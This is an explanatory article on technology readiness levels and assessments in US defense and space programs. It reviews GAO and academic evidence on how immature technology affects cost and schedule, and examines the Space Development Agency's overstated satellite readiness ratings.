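# Failures of technology readiness assessments in defense and space programs, and what they suggest about AGI level claims

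## What is a technology readiness assessment?

A technology readiness assessment (TRA) is a review of how far a program has proven the new technology it depends on. Government agencies use it mostly for expensive and complicated systems, such as fighter aircraft, submarines, satellites, and nuclear waste treatment plants. Reviewers identify the program's critical technologies and give each one a technology readiness level (TRL) from 1 to 9. TRL 1 means scientists have observed a basic principle, and TRL 9 means the finished system has worked in real use. The reviewers then report the test evidence behind each rating to the official who decides whether the program moves to its next phase, which is usually far more expensive.

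A NASA researcher devised a seven-level version of the technology readiness level (TRL) scale in 1974, and formal definitions followed in 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 1999 GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, linked immature technology to late and over-budget weapon programs and recommended wider use of TRLs. The Pentagon endorsed them in 2001 and produced its first assessment handbook in 2003, according to the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). NASA's list of the scale's main documents (2023) also includes a 2008 European Space Agency handbook and a 2020 NASA best-practices guide.

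### One sensor, nine levels

Suppose a company wants to build an infrared sensor for a satellite that spots wildfires. The sensor's selling point is a new detector material that doesn't need a heavy cooler. The sensor is fictional, but the right-hand column follows the kinds of evidence that GAO lists for each level.

| TRL | What the level means | What the sensor's builders would have to show |
|---|---|---|
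| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principle | A published paper on how the material responds to infrared light |
| 2 | Someone has worked out a use for it | An analysis, still on paper, of how such a detector could pick out a fire from orbit |
| 3 | Laboratory work confirms the critical function | Measurements on a single detector element, set against the predictions |
| 4 | The basic parts work together in a laboratory | A "breadboard", a rough assembly that resembles the final sensor in function only, detecting a hot plate across a workbench |
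| 5 | The parts work together in a relevant environment | A much better breadboard, connected to realistic supporting equipment, detecting simulated fires in a cold vacuum chamber |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment | A prototype close to the final sensor in performance, weight and volume, doing the same job under the main stresses of orbit |
| 7 | A prototype near the final design works in the operational environment | The prototype riding on a test satellite and finding real fires |
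| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The final sensor, installed in its own satellite, meeting its specifications across the expected range of conditions |
| 9 | The finished system works on real missions | Reports from a fire season in which agencies relied on the satellite |

The definitions also apply to software, but the evidence is different. To rate a program's software at TRL 6, the Department of Defense wants results on realistic problems at full scale. For TRL 7, it wants acceptable performance with the loads, users, security conditions and patchy communications found in actual service.

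### From TRL 5 to TRL 7

As the TRL rises, engineers change what they test and where they test it. TRL 5 and TRL 6 both call for tests in a relevant environment, meaning conditions that reproduce the most important and most stressful parts of real use, but the hardware differs. A breadboard at TRL 5 can be the wrong size and weight, while the prototype at TRL 6 has to be close to the final size and weight. This matters because a lens mount that holds still in a bulky laboratory rig may flex once the builders have trimmed it for launch.

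At TRL 7, engineers test the technology in an operational environment, meaning the real conditions of use. As the Department of Defense defines this environment, they test there to find design problems that nobody had discovered. Earlier tests in a relevant environment check whether the design needs changes to do its job under stress. GAO advises assessors to build the relevant environment from the features of real use that they judge risky for the technology, so the simulation contains only the stresses its designers thought to include.

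How much simulation is enough depends on the technology. In one of the guidebook's cases, a test from a tall tower may be enough for TRL 5 if a missile's sensor only needs the right range and angle to a target. If motion matters, as it nearly always does for missile guidance, the usual standard is to carry the sensor on an aircraft in flight for TRL 5 and to fly it on a prototype or stand-in missile for TRL 6. A technology can also be further along for one user than for another, because the operational environment depends on the use. In another case, vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots had already tried early versions of a small display that projects images into a soldier's eye, and the department put the technology at TRL 6. To reach TRL 7 for the infantry, the display would have to work for soldiers on foot, in bad weather and over long distances.

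The department asks for testing across the full range of intended uses, or testing in the important ones plus accepted analysis that extends the results to the rest. A few demonstrations under favorable conditions don't meet either standard.

TRL 7 requires a demonstration in the operational environment, which for a satellite is orbit. This is hard to demand before development starts, because the builders of the wildfire sensor would have to pay for a launch and a host spacecraft before anyone had approved the real one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) normally counts a technology as mature at TRL 7, but it counts a satellite technology as mature at TRL 6 because testing in space is difficult. A satellite technology that auditors call mature may therefore never have faced the conditions that reveal unexpected problems.

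Even TRL 6 takes more than the routine tests for space hardware. Manufacturers expose equipment to vacuum, extreme temperatures and radiation to qualify it for launch, but the Department of Defense warns that this is not the same as a demonstration in a relevant environment, presumably because qualification shows that the hardware will survive, whereas TRL 6 requires it to perform its function. Agencies also word the levels differently. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, from NASA's Earth Science Technology Office, adds "ground or space" to every level from 6 to 9. Ground equipment can clearly reach TRL 9 under that wording, but it is less clear whether a ground test could ever put an orbiting sensor at TRL 7.

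### How an assessment works

An assessment starts with a list of the program's critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way. A new paint on the wildfire satellite is not critical if the mission would succeed without it, and neither is a mirror of a type that has flown for decades. But if the satellite exposes that mirror to much stronger radiation than before, the mirror belongs on the list because its past flights did not test it under those conditions.

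GAO suggests searching systematically by going through the program's work breakdown structure, which lists every part and task in a hierarchy, and asking two sets of questions about each item. The technical questions cover whether the item is new, has been modified, or must perform beyond what it has already demonstrated. The program questions cover whether a poor understanding of the item could affect cost, schedule or performance. An item with at least one yes in each set goes on the initial list. Listing too many items diverts money from the technologies that most need work, but omitting some can leave a fatal weakness unexamined.

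GAO recommends that a team of three to five experts, normally from outside the program, then review the evidence. They read the test reports, interview the people who ran the tests, and decide whether both the test article and the test environment were good enough for the level in question. They also check that the tests were repeated enough times to rule out luck. If the evidence is insufficient, they ask for more, and occasionally they conclude that they cannot assign a level. When a large program groups its technologies, each group takes the level of its least mature technology, so a sensor package with a detector at TRL 5 and everything else at TRL 8 is at TRL 5.

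The assessment report should give each technology's level, the evidence for it and any dissent. If a technology falls short, the program's main options are to switch to a more mature alternative, persuade the users to relax the requirement, or keep developing the technology under a written plan. Managers can also run less formal assessments between major decisions to check progress. GAO calls these "knowledge-building" assessments and does not treat them as pass-or-fail. Many are self-assessments, in which the organization that builds the technology or runs the program gives the rating.

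In a major weapon program the work falls to several parties, and the Department of Defense describes their roles in some detail:

- The contractor builds the technology and supplies test data.
- The program office manages the program for the government. Its manager proposes the critical technologies, chooses the experts (in consultation with the Pentagon's research and engineering chief and with superiors' approval), and prepares the report that carries their findings. The manager may add a cover memorandum that disagrees with them.
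- The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering reviews the list and the report, then gives an independent opinion on whether the technology has worked in a relevant environment.
- The milestone decision authority, a senior acquisition official, makes the decision. This official can approve the next phase, defer it until the technology matures, look for requirements to relax, or waive the maturity requirement if the plan for managing the risk seems adequate.

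The expert team and the Under Secretary's review are the two independent parts of this process. The program office does most of the remaining work, and it has the most to lose from a low rating.

Auditors from outside the program examine whether its readiness levels were justified and what the program did about them, often after funding has begun. These auditors are GAO, which reports to Congress, and inspectors general, who work independently inside a department or agency such as the Department of Defense or NASA. Neither takes part in the program's own assessment.

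### Milestone B and the middle tier

Large weapon programs traditionally go through Milestone B, the decision that formally starts development and commits major resources to it. A program generally counts as major if it expects to spend more than $1 billion on research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars. Before Milestone B, the law requires the deciding official to certify that the technology has worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to TRL 6, unless the requirement is waived. GAO calls for TRL 7. A program can therefore satisfy the law and still appear in GAO's reports as immature, and some arguments between auditors and program offices are about that one-level difference.

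The middle tier of acquisition is a faster route for programs that aim to produce a working prototype or field a system within five years. Congress excluded these programs from the legal definition of a major program regardless of cost, so the Milestone B certification does not apply to them. In 2026, GAO counted 23 of the most expensive middle-tier programs, with planned spending of at least $49 billion, alongside 75 major programs on the traditional route.

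A middle-tier program can still commission a careful assessment. The Navy did so for the Next Generation Jammer Low-Band, a pod that fits on an aircraft and disrupts enemy radar. According to GAO, the Navy awarded two contracts in October 2018, each requiring the company to demonstrate prototypes in a relevant environment. In July 2019 an independent Navy team reviewed both designs, using the companies' self-assessments and supplementary information. The team found the technology ready enough, and the program then proposed the middle tier partly on that basis.

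Outsiders have a harder time finding out how ready the technology in middle-tier programs is. For its 2026 review, GAO sent these programs a questionnaire asking them to name their critical technologies and give the current TRL of each. GAO also collected program documents and talked to officials, but the TRLs originally came from the program offices. If those offices tend to overrate their own technology, GAO's counts of immature technology are probably too low.

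### What a TRL does not measure

A TRL records what a technology has demonstrated so far. It does not estimate how much the remaining work will cost or how long it will take, and GAO states that an assessment does not assign a program a level of risk. The assessment identifies gaps in the evidence, which other analysts can use in cost and risk estimates.

A TRL also doesn't measure how hard it will be to reach the next level. The levels are in order but not evenly spaced, so one technology at TRL 5 may be a few months away from TRL 6 while another is a decade away. Engineers have invented separate scales for this difficulty. One of them, the Research and Development Degree of Difficulty, rates how hard it is to get from the current level to the desired one, on a scale from 1 (least difficult) to 5 (very difficult).

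High TRLs do not show that the parts will work together. The higher levels do require each technology to operate with some neighboring parts, but each rating still covers only one technology. The wildfire satellite's sensor and pointing mechanism might both be at TRL 6, yet the satellite could produce blurred pictures because the mechanism shakes the sensor. Integration readiness levels and system readiness levels address that problem, and manufacturing readiness levels address whether a factory can make the product repeatedly. An assessment may also leave out reliability, safety and ease of use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) covers a separate scale for how ready a technology is for the people who will operate it.

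Ratings also become outdated as requirements change and designers swap components, so a level based on last year's design may not apply to this year's. Ratings have no official expiry date, but experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for between one and six months, depending on the type of technology and how fast it is changing.

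## Do programs that start with immature technology do worse?

Programs that start with immature technology finish later on average, and in GAO's figures they also overrun their budgets by more. The evidence on delay is better than the evidence on cost. Neither cleanly separates the effect of immature technology from the effect of a program's ambition, because ambitious programs are the ones that need new technology.

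### The 1999 study

The best-known evidence is GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), which covered 23 technologies. GAO visited six companies known for developing advanced products quickly and examined four technologies from two of them, Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. The other 19 came from five weapon programs and included some that had caused problems and some that hadn't. GAO asked the managers of each technology to look back and say what TRL it had reached when it entered the product or program. The answers ranged from TRL 2 to 9.

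GAO reported budget and schedule results for only four products, which used 13 of the 23 technologies:

| Product | TRL of its new technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche, an Army helicopter | 3 for the avionics, infrared sensor and helmet display; 5 for the engine and rotor | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition (BAT), an Army weapon that finds tanks by their sound | 2 for the acoustic sensor; 3 for four others | 88% | 62% |
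| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 for the solar cells | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8 for adaptive cruise control and voice controls | None | None |

The Department of Defense told GAO that the cost of an 11-year development program historically grows by 30 percent. The costs of both Army programs grew by about three times that.

When the Army launched BAT, engineers were still defining the acoustic sensor in paper studies, and the Army didn't build a prototype sensor for more than six years. On Comanche, the contractor struggled to get the avionics modules to work at the same time within the size and weight limits. Ten years after the program started, neither the avionics nor the infrared sensor had got past TRL 5.

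Hughes and Ford both waited for new technology to mature before using it in a product. Hughes put off the HS-702 until its solar cells were ready, which took more than ten years. Ford spent about as long on voice controls before allowing them into the Jaguar program in 1995. Ford also rejected a night vision system that had reached TRL 8 because it cost too much. The Army couldn't do the same with Comanche because the program's requirements made the new sensors and avionics mandatory.

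GAO cautioned that immature technology was only one of many causes of the Comanche overrun. The Army had also changed the program's scope, funding and pace to keep it affordable. Within the program, though, the engine and rotor, which started at TRL 5, caused few problems, while the avionics and infrared sensor, which started at TRL 3, contributed to the overrun. The same budget changes affected all of these technologies, so they can't explain the difference. The type of engineering might, since getting avionics modules to work together is a different job from improving a rotor.

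The contrast between the Army programs and the companies is weaker than the table makes it look:

- GAO picked the companies for their success, and both of the good results are commercial while both of the bad ones are military. With four products, there is no way to tell the effect of maturity from the effect of everything else that separates Ford from the Army.
- The two groups started the clock at different points. GAO rated the commercial technologies at the start of product development, but it rated the military ones at program launch, which usually comes several years earlier. Estimates made that early would probably be worse even if the technology were equally mature.
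- The managers gave their ratings in hindsight. They knew which technologies had caused trouble, and may have marked those down.

I think hindsight explains only a small part of the spread, because some of the ratings rest on dated events.

The Navy tested a new periscope at sea on the submarine USS Memphis in 1992 and 1993, before including it in the requirements for the Virginia class. That test and BAT's lack of a prototype are equally easy to check.

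Nine of the other ten technologies belonged to three weapon programs that were too young to judge in 1999, and later reports show what became of two of those programs. GAO had warned that the key technologies of the Airborne Laser, a missile-killing laser on a Boeing 747, were much less mature when the program began. The warning held up. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) found that none of the laser's seven critical technologies was fully mature ten years into the program. GAO had also praised the Marines' Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle for maturing its technology early. By 2007 that vehicle, now called the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, had mature technology and a stable design, but it proved unreliable in testing before production, a problem that TRLs don't measure. The Marines delayed production, and the estimated cost per vehicle had risen by 34 percent.

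### GAO's annual comparisons

GAO later made the same comparison with more programs. Its annual reviews sorted weapon programs by whether all their critical technologies had been mature at the start of development, meaning TRL 7, or TRL 6 for satellites. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), development costs had grown by an average of 4.8 percent in the programs that started mature and 34.9 percent in those that didn't. The 2007 review gave a fuller set of figures:

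| Average change from the first full estimate | Started mature | Started immature |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by program cost | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Development cost, each program counted equally | 7% | 56% |
| Cost per unit, weighted by program cost | Under 1% | 30% |
| Cost per unit, each program counted equally | 21% | 31% |
| Delay | Under 1 month | Over 20 months |

The size of these gaps depends heavily on how the programs are weighted. The F-35 fighter and the Army's Future Combat Systems both started with immature technology, and together they made up more than half of the original estimated cost of the 27 programs that GAO tracked from the start of development that year. If each program counts equally, the gap in development cost widens, but the gap in unit cost shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 10.

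The group that started mature was also tiny. In 2006, GAO knew the starting maturity of 30 programs, and three of them (10 percent) had started mature. The share in 2007 was 16 percent, so the group probably had four or five programs. In a group this small, one program can change the average a lot. Programs that met the Department of Defense's lower standard of TRL 6 had average development cost growth of 18.8 percent in the 2006 review and 8.4 percent in the 2007 review. Most of the programs were the same in both years, so the second review does not independently confirm the first.

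The program offices supplied the maturity ratings. In most cases GAO didn't check the ratings or the choice of critical technologies, and it couldn't always reconstruct how mature a technology had been years earlier. Random errors in the ratings would make the two groups look more alike than they were. But if offices with troubled programs tended to blame their technology afterwards, the measured difference between the groups would be too large.

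The true gap is probably wider, because many of the programs were unfinished and overruns tend to appear late. GAO found that costs grew by 28.3 percent in total across 29 programs that had completed development, and about 70 percent of that growth came after the critical design review, roughly halfway through. The 16 programs in the 2006 review that hadn't reached that point had all started with immature technology, so much of their cost growth was probably still to come.

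### Spacecraft delays

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, looked at 28 NASA programs. They measured delay as a percentage of the first schedule estimate, so a program estimated at four years that took six was 50 percent late. To get one TRL for a whole program, they averaged the levels of its components, gave expensive components more weight, and rounded down, so an average of 4.62 counted as TRL 4.

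| TRL at the start | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

The largest drop comes between TRL 5 and TRL 6, which fits GAO's threshold for satellites. But each level had fewer than six programs on average, so the exact position of the drop could easily be due to chance.

Dubos and colleagues then fitted a curve to the averages:

average delay = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

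Here a delay of 1 means 100 percent. Each extra level cuts the expected delay by about 43 percent, because e^(−0.56) is about 0.57. The curve accounts for 94 percent of the variation among the five averages, but the 28 individual programs differed much more. At every level, including TRL 4, at least one program finished almost on time, but the worst delays were much longer for programs that started with less mature technology. A second curve, fitted to the worst delay at each level, gives about 210 percent at TRL 4 and 21 percent at TRL 8.

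Based on these results, Dubos and colleagues also recommend adding 43 percent to the schedule of a program that starts at TRL 6, to give it an 80 percent chance of finishing on time. For a five-year program, that's about two extra years. They had too few programs to work out the real distribution of delays, so they assumed a bell curve, and the 43 percent depends on that assumption.

Several papers use this same sample. Lee and Thomas had already used it to model cost growth, and *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) used it to re-examine some of the claims about delay. The number of publications therefore overstates how many spacecraft programs researchers have studied.

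### Weapon programs and the missing cost effect

The main statistical work on weapons comes from Daniel Katz and his coauthors, who used data from GAO's annual reviews. *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012) gives preliminary results for 32 weapon systems, chosen from 54 with enough data and split evenly among Air Force, Army, Navy and joint programs. Systems that started with less mature technology had longer delays and more growth in unit cost.

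A later paper, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015), again found that technology maturity affected the schedule, but it did not find the earlier effect on cost. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both. Katz's dissertation of the same title also compared the two official standards. Programs that met GAO's technology standard had smaller schedule changes, but there was no good evidence that meeting the Department of Defense's standard affected either cost or schedule. Another dissertation, *Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk in Major DoD Programs*, reports that earlier research linked a system's overall maturity to delay but found no statistically significant link to cost growth.

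This is hard to reconcile with GAO's cost comparison, which appears to show a large difference. The choice of measure may explain part of the discrepancy. The 2012 work used unit cost, and GAO's own figures show only a modest gap on that measure when each program counts equally. Sample size may also contribute. Among 21 of the completed programs in GAO's 2006 review, changes in development cost ranged from a 16 percent decrease to a 129 percent increase. When results vary that much, a test on a few dozen programs can easily miss a real effect.

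### Are these just harder programs?

A program that needs a new kind of sensor is usually difficult in other ways too. It may have more parts to integrate and more demanding users, and both could cause overruns even if the sensor worked from the first day. *An Evaluation of the Relationship Between Critical Technology Developments and Technology Maturity* found that systems were significantly more likely to count as mature if they reused existing technology as originally designed. The mature group in any comparison is therefore likely to contain more programs that attempted little that was new. Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues argue that studies of overruns need to account for program complexity and planned duration as well as maturity. The GAO and NASA comparisons don't adjust for complexity or duration.

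Optimism could produce the same pattern. An overrun is measured against an estimate, so a low estimate can cause one even without a technical failure. GAO observed in 2007 that program managers' incentives encouraged low cost estimates and optimistic schedules. A manager who believes an unproven technology will soon be ready may well be too optimistic about the rest of the program. If so, requiring mature technology would remove only some of the overrun.

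The measured delay also covers only the time after a program's launch, so moving technical work to before the launch reduces the delay even if users get the product no sooner. Ford's voice controls, for example, caused no delay in the Jaguar program because Ford had done the slow part of the work beforehand, over more than a decade. GAO reasonably replied that the same work costs less when a small research team does it than when a large engineering workforce is waiting for the result. It cited industry experts who said that fixing a problem before product development cuts the cost by a factor of ten. But that is an estimate, and none of the comparisons above counts the money spent before launch.

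Finally, the benefit may come partly from building and testing the prototype that TRL 7 calls for, rather than from the maturity of the technology. Copeland (2015), in *Effects of System Prototype Demonstrations on Weapons Systems*, points out that these demonstrations confirm that the technology works and also reduce other development risks early. This would help explain why Katz and colleagues found that design maturity played a stronger role, and why GAO's higher standard did better than the Department of Defense's.

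### What survives

The link between immature technology and delay is fairly well supported. It appears in both NASA spacecraft and weapon programs, under different definitions of maturity. The Comanche and BAT programs show how immature technology can cause delay, since engineers were still trying to make the sensors work years after the programs had made plans that depended on them. Program difficulty and managers' optimism probably explain some of the delay, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

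The case that immature technology raises costs is weaker. The National Academies report *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012) concluded that the maturity of technology at the start is a "critical determinant" of cost, schedule and performance, which is a stronger claim about cost than the statistics support. Delays probably add some cost, because late programs have to keep paying their engineers, but GAO's gap of 30 percentage points is not a good estimate of what a program would save by waiting for its technology to mature.

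For a single program, a low TRL is better evidence of uncertainty than of failure. Some of NASA's least mature programs finished close to schedule, perhaps because their planners had allowed extra time. A high TRL doesn't rule out later problems, as the Marines found when their vehicle kept breaking down. These conclusions assume that the ratings were roughly right, but most of them came from the people running the programs.

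## How have programs claimed more readiness than they had shown?

Some programs have repeated contractors' readiness ratings without checking them, or still treated a part as proven after modifying it for a new job. Others have given a single rating to a system with many new parts, or lowered a demonstration's goal and then said the demonstration met it. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reports that the Space Development Agency, which buys satellites for the US military, did all four while developing satellites to track missiles.

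### What the agency claimed

The Department of Defense set up the agency in 2019 to build a network of small satellites in low Earth orbit. The network needs at least 300 to 500 satellites, and the department plans to spend nearly $35 billion on it through fiscal year 2029. Tracking satellites carry infrared sensors that detect a missile's heat. Transport satellites pass the data around the network and down to the ground. The hardest targets are hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver in flight and are dimmer than the missiles that older satellites were designed to detect.

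Each satellite lasts about five years, and the agency orders a new batch, called a tranche, every two years. Tranche 0 was a demonstration with eight tracking satellites. Tranche 1 is the first batch meant for real use, and Tranche 2 is supposed to improve on it. From Tranche 1 onward, the tracking satellites in each batch form their own middle-tier program, so the Milestone B certification doesn't apply to them.

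The agency gave two sets of ratings for the tracking satellites:

| | Tranche 1 | Tranche 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TRL demonstrated before the tranche began, according to agency documents from August 2024 | 6 | 7 |
| Current TRL, according to an agency self-assessment from July 2024 | 7 | 8 |

GAO found that the first row was inaccurate. L3Harris, which builds satellites for all three tranches, was still demonstrating its Tranche 0 design in orbit. The other contractors were Northrop Grumman for Tranche 1, and Lockheed Martin and Sierra Space for Tranche 2. None of those three had demonstrated a tracking satellite in low Earth orbit before the tranches began.

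This evidence is stronger against the Tranche 2 claim than against the Tranche 1 claim, because TRL 7 requires a demonstration in orbit, while a satellite could in principle reach TRL 6 through ground tests.

The better evidence against the Tranche 1 claim is one contractor's rating of its flight software, which runs the body of the satellite. When the program started, the contractor rated the software at TRL 4, the level for laboratory tests. It planned to reach TRL 6 by the critical design review, when a program decides whether its design is ready to build, but it missed that target and had to do unplanned work. A satellite can't work without flight software, so at least this contractor's satellite had not reached TRL 6 when the program began.

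The Tranche 2 rating in the table's second row is harder to defend than the Tranche 1 rating in the first. For Tranche 1, the agency could perhaps have argued that the Tranche 0 satellites already in orbit were prototypes of the new ones, although that wouldn't cover Northrop Grumman, which had built no tracking satellites for Tranche 0. The agency had no such argument for Tranche 2. It rated those satellites TRL 8, which means that the finished system has passed its tests, even though they were further behind in design than the Tranche 1 satellites. Two years later, GAO reported in its July 2026 review of weapon programs that one of the three Tranche 2 contractors still had not completed its critical design review, so its design wasn't ready to build.

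GAO doesn't explain why the agency rated the less developed satellites higher. The agency may have expected each tranche to build on the one before and added a level for each generation. That would fit both rows of the table, but the TRL would then describe the plan, when it is supposed to describe test results.

The agency also expected Tranche 1 to reach TRL 9 after a successful "capstone" demonstration, because the satellites would then have worked in their operational environment. GAO pointed out that this would show only TRL 7, because TRL 9 requires success in actual missions.

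### Proven for something else

The agency rated its technologies as mature mainly because it was buying commercial products, and it cited the wide variety of proven products on the market. Private companies had already developed satellite bodies, known as buses, and flown them in space. Using them was supposed to save years of development.

GAO found that commercial buses and their flight software needed significant development that the Tranche 1 contractors hadn't planned. The contractors also had to modify infrared sensors that had worked elsewhere. The products' earlier record was therefore evidence of readiness only to the extent that the old conditions matched the new ones.

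Laser terminals, which send data between satellites on a narrow beam of light, show how the conditions can differ. Commercial companies had been developing them for several years. According to GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025), some commercial terminals transmit 100 gigabits per second, while the agency's standard requires only 2.5. The agency chose the lower rate partly because the military's encryption can't handle higher ones. Its standard also requires a particular waveform, the pattern of light that carries the data. Some suppliers could reuse their commercial components, but others had to develop a different design, so the success of their commercial terminals was only indirect evidence that the new ones would work.

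The same mistake affected equipment on the ground. General Dynamics, which was building the ground system, planned to reuse a lot of existing software, but the software was outdated and didn't meet the department's cybersecurity rules. The company had estimated that this part of the work would cost $743,000. By June 2024 the estimate had grown about ninefold, to $6.8 million. GAO gives no TRL for this software, but the plan relied on much the same reasoning as the satellite ratings.

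Some of the agency's problems arose because companies misunderstood what they were supposed to build, not because anyone misjudged the technology. Raytheon won a contract for seven extra tracking satellites in February 2023 and asked to end it later that year. The company told GAO that it had understood the job of detecting and tracking missiles but had missed other parts of the mission. For example, a satellite that loses its network connection has to keep working without instructions from the ground, which requires a lot more software. General Dynamics also said that the agency added integration work after awarding its contract. Accurate TRLs might not have prevented either problem.

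A program can use commercial technology without inflating its ratings. The Space Force's planned Protected Tactical SATCOM-Global communications satellites also rely on commercial technology, but the program has identified five separate critical technologies, all of which have worked in space on other satellites. GAO accepts that the five are mature but warns that the program may have trouble integrating them.

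### One rating for a whole satellite

In its documents for the department, the agency listed each tracking satellite as a single critical technology. Each satellite contains an infrared sensor, laser terminals, a data processor and flight software, which were at different stages of development. GAO concluded that the agency was identifying too few critical technologies and that a rating for the whole satellite gave little insight into its parts.

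The table below shows how this can hide a problem. The flight software's level is the real one from the start of Tranche 1. The other levels are invented, because GAO gives a TRL only for the software.

| Part of the satellite | TRL |
|---|---|
| Bus | 7 |
| Infrared sensor | 6 |
| Laser terminal | 6 |
| Data processor | 6 |
| Flight software | 4 |
| Average of the five | 5.8 |
| Lowest of the five | 4 |

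Under GAO's rule for groups of technologies, the flight software makes the whole satellite TRL 4. Someone who had to pick one number would probably say 6, which is the most common level and the rounded average. A manager who saw a 6 would think the satellite was mature, even though its flight software had worked only in a laboratory.

The agency could have kept its single rating and avoided the overstatement by using the lowest level, but the rating would still have lacked detail. A manager who sees only "TRL 4" can't tell whether to send more programmers or order a different sensor.

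Each of the agency's ratings covered a whole tranche of satellites, which included different designs from two or three companies. A rating could therefore reflect one company's well-tested satellite and hide the fact that another company's was untested.

Other missile-warning programs list their critical technologies separately. The Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared program, which is building two much larger satellites for a high orbit, lists 18. All 18 were mature by July 2025, according to GAO. A third program, for satellites in medium orbits, lists two, including the laser terminal. Its program office rates the terminal a medium risk, partly because it failed early tests. The Space Development Agency's satellites also depend on laser terminals, but a single rating for the whole satellite doesn't show the terminal's risk separately.

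The high-orbit program ran into problems despite its longer list of technologies. The company building its main instrument reports an overrun of about $340 million, which it attributes to complex software and engineering challenges. The first satellite was finished four months late. A detailed assessment can show managers where the technology is weak, but they still have to fix those weaknesses, and some problems may come from outside the listed technologies.

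### Where the warning was lost

The agency told GAO that it relied on its contractors' informal assessments of how mature the technology was. GAO found that the agency hadn't reviewed the critical technologies well enough to know whether the contractors' assessments were accurate. Without that knowledge, it also couldn't tell whether their costs and schedules were reasonable.

Contractors have reasons to be optimistic about readiness. One company told GAO that it would have stopped bidding if it had lost the Tranche 2 competition, because it would have been too far behind to build the number of satellites needed later. A company in that position could easily worry about losing the contract over a low rating.

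But contractor optimism doesn't explain the flight software, because the contractor itself rated it TRL 4, lower than the TRL 6 that the agency later claimed for the satellites as a whole. At least here, the contractor had given a candid rating and the agency's summary didn't reflect it. To prevent this, the agency needed to collect the ratings for individual parts and include the low ones in its own documents.

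The agency was also more optimistic about the launch schedule than its contractors' schedules supported. In June 2024 the schedules of both Tranche 1 tracking contractors showed that they would miss their planned launch dates of April and June 2025. In July, the same month as the self-assessment that put the satellites at TRL 7 and 8, the agency told GAO that launches were on track to begin in April. In early 2025 it said that the launches had slipped to the fall.

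### The laser links

The agency describes laser communication as central to the network, because only lasers can carry data fast enough. Its plan for Tranche 0 included a mesh network, in which satellites automatically find the best route for data and reroute it if one of them fails. The mesh network was part of the tranche's "minimum viable product", which the agency defines as a version with just enough features for early customers to use it and give feedback. In April 2022, planning documents scheduled the mesh demonstration for six months after the first launches.

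GAO identified eight steps toward such a network and counted how many of the four Tranche 0 contractors had achieved each by December 2024. A "plane" is an orbital path that several satellites share, one behind another.

| Step | Contractors that had shown it |
|---|---|
| Link between terminals from the same supplier, same plane | 2 |
| Data sent between terminals from the same supplier, same plane | 1 |
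| Link between terminals from different suppliers, same plane | 0 |
| Data sent between terminals from different suppliers, same plane | 0 |
| Link from space to ground | 1 |
| Data sent from space to ground | 0 |
| Link between two planes | 0 |
| Data sent between two planes | 0 |

The missing steps include the most difficult ones. Satellites in the same orbital plane stay roughly the same distance apart, so they may need to find each other only once. Satellites in different planes move toward each other and then apart, so each has to connect quickly to a new satellite before it loses sight of the previous one. Even the easiest step, linking two satellites from the same contractor, took longer than expected. The first contractor to do it needed about 11 months, partly because engineers had to diagnose faults from the ground and send up corrected software.

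Laboratory tests had given only partial warning. For Tranche 0, the Naval Research Laboratory checked that different terminals used compatible signals, but it didn't test whether they could point at each other, make contact and stay locked on. It added that test for Tranche 1. But testing officials told GAO that a laboratory can't reproduce some conditions in space, including the full effects of extreme temperature changes.

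By then the agency had awarded almost $10 billion in contracts for Tranches 1 and 2. GAO recommended that the agency demonstrate the minimum viable product in orbit before investing further. The department agreed with the recommendations but said the agency was already carrying them out and had met the minimum viable product for Tranche 0. In its 2026 report, GAO replied that the agency had scaled back that product.

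The agency and GAO judged Tranche 0 against different goals. The agency said it didn't have to demonstrate a mesh network or all eight steps. It may be right that it broke no formal requirement, since GAO drew up the list of steps itself and a contract can describe an intention without making it a condition of success. But the agency's own plans for Tranche 0 included the mesh network, which it now plans to deliver in Tranche 1. Someone who heard only that Tranche 0 had met its goal would think the agency had tested much more than it had.

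Later results were better but still limited. By July 2025, SpaceX and York Space Systems had linked their satellites in orbit. Both companies had bought their terminals from Tesat, so the link didn't show that terminals from different suppliers could work together. The Tranche 1 contractors were relying on different suppliers, and GAO found that none of these suppliers had made a link in orbit. One contractor, however, was combining a new supplier's equipment with Tesat's.

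The agency had seen a disappointing laser test before. In 2021 and 2022 it worked with two military research organizations on an earlier pair of satellites. The satellites were supposed to connect at 2,400 kilometers, but because of propulsion problems they connected at 113 kilometers. They also couldn't stay locked on to a receiver on the ground. Officials told GAO that the demonstration had achieved all of its planned objectives but missed some "stretch goals". It did establish a link and transmit data, so it wasn't a failure. Still, the contracts for the new network require terminals that can connect at up to 6,500 kilometers, more than 50 times the distance achieved in the test.

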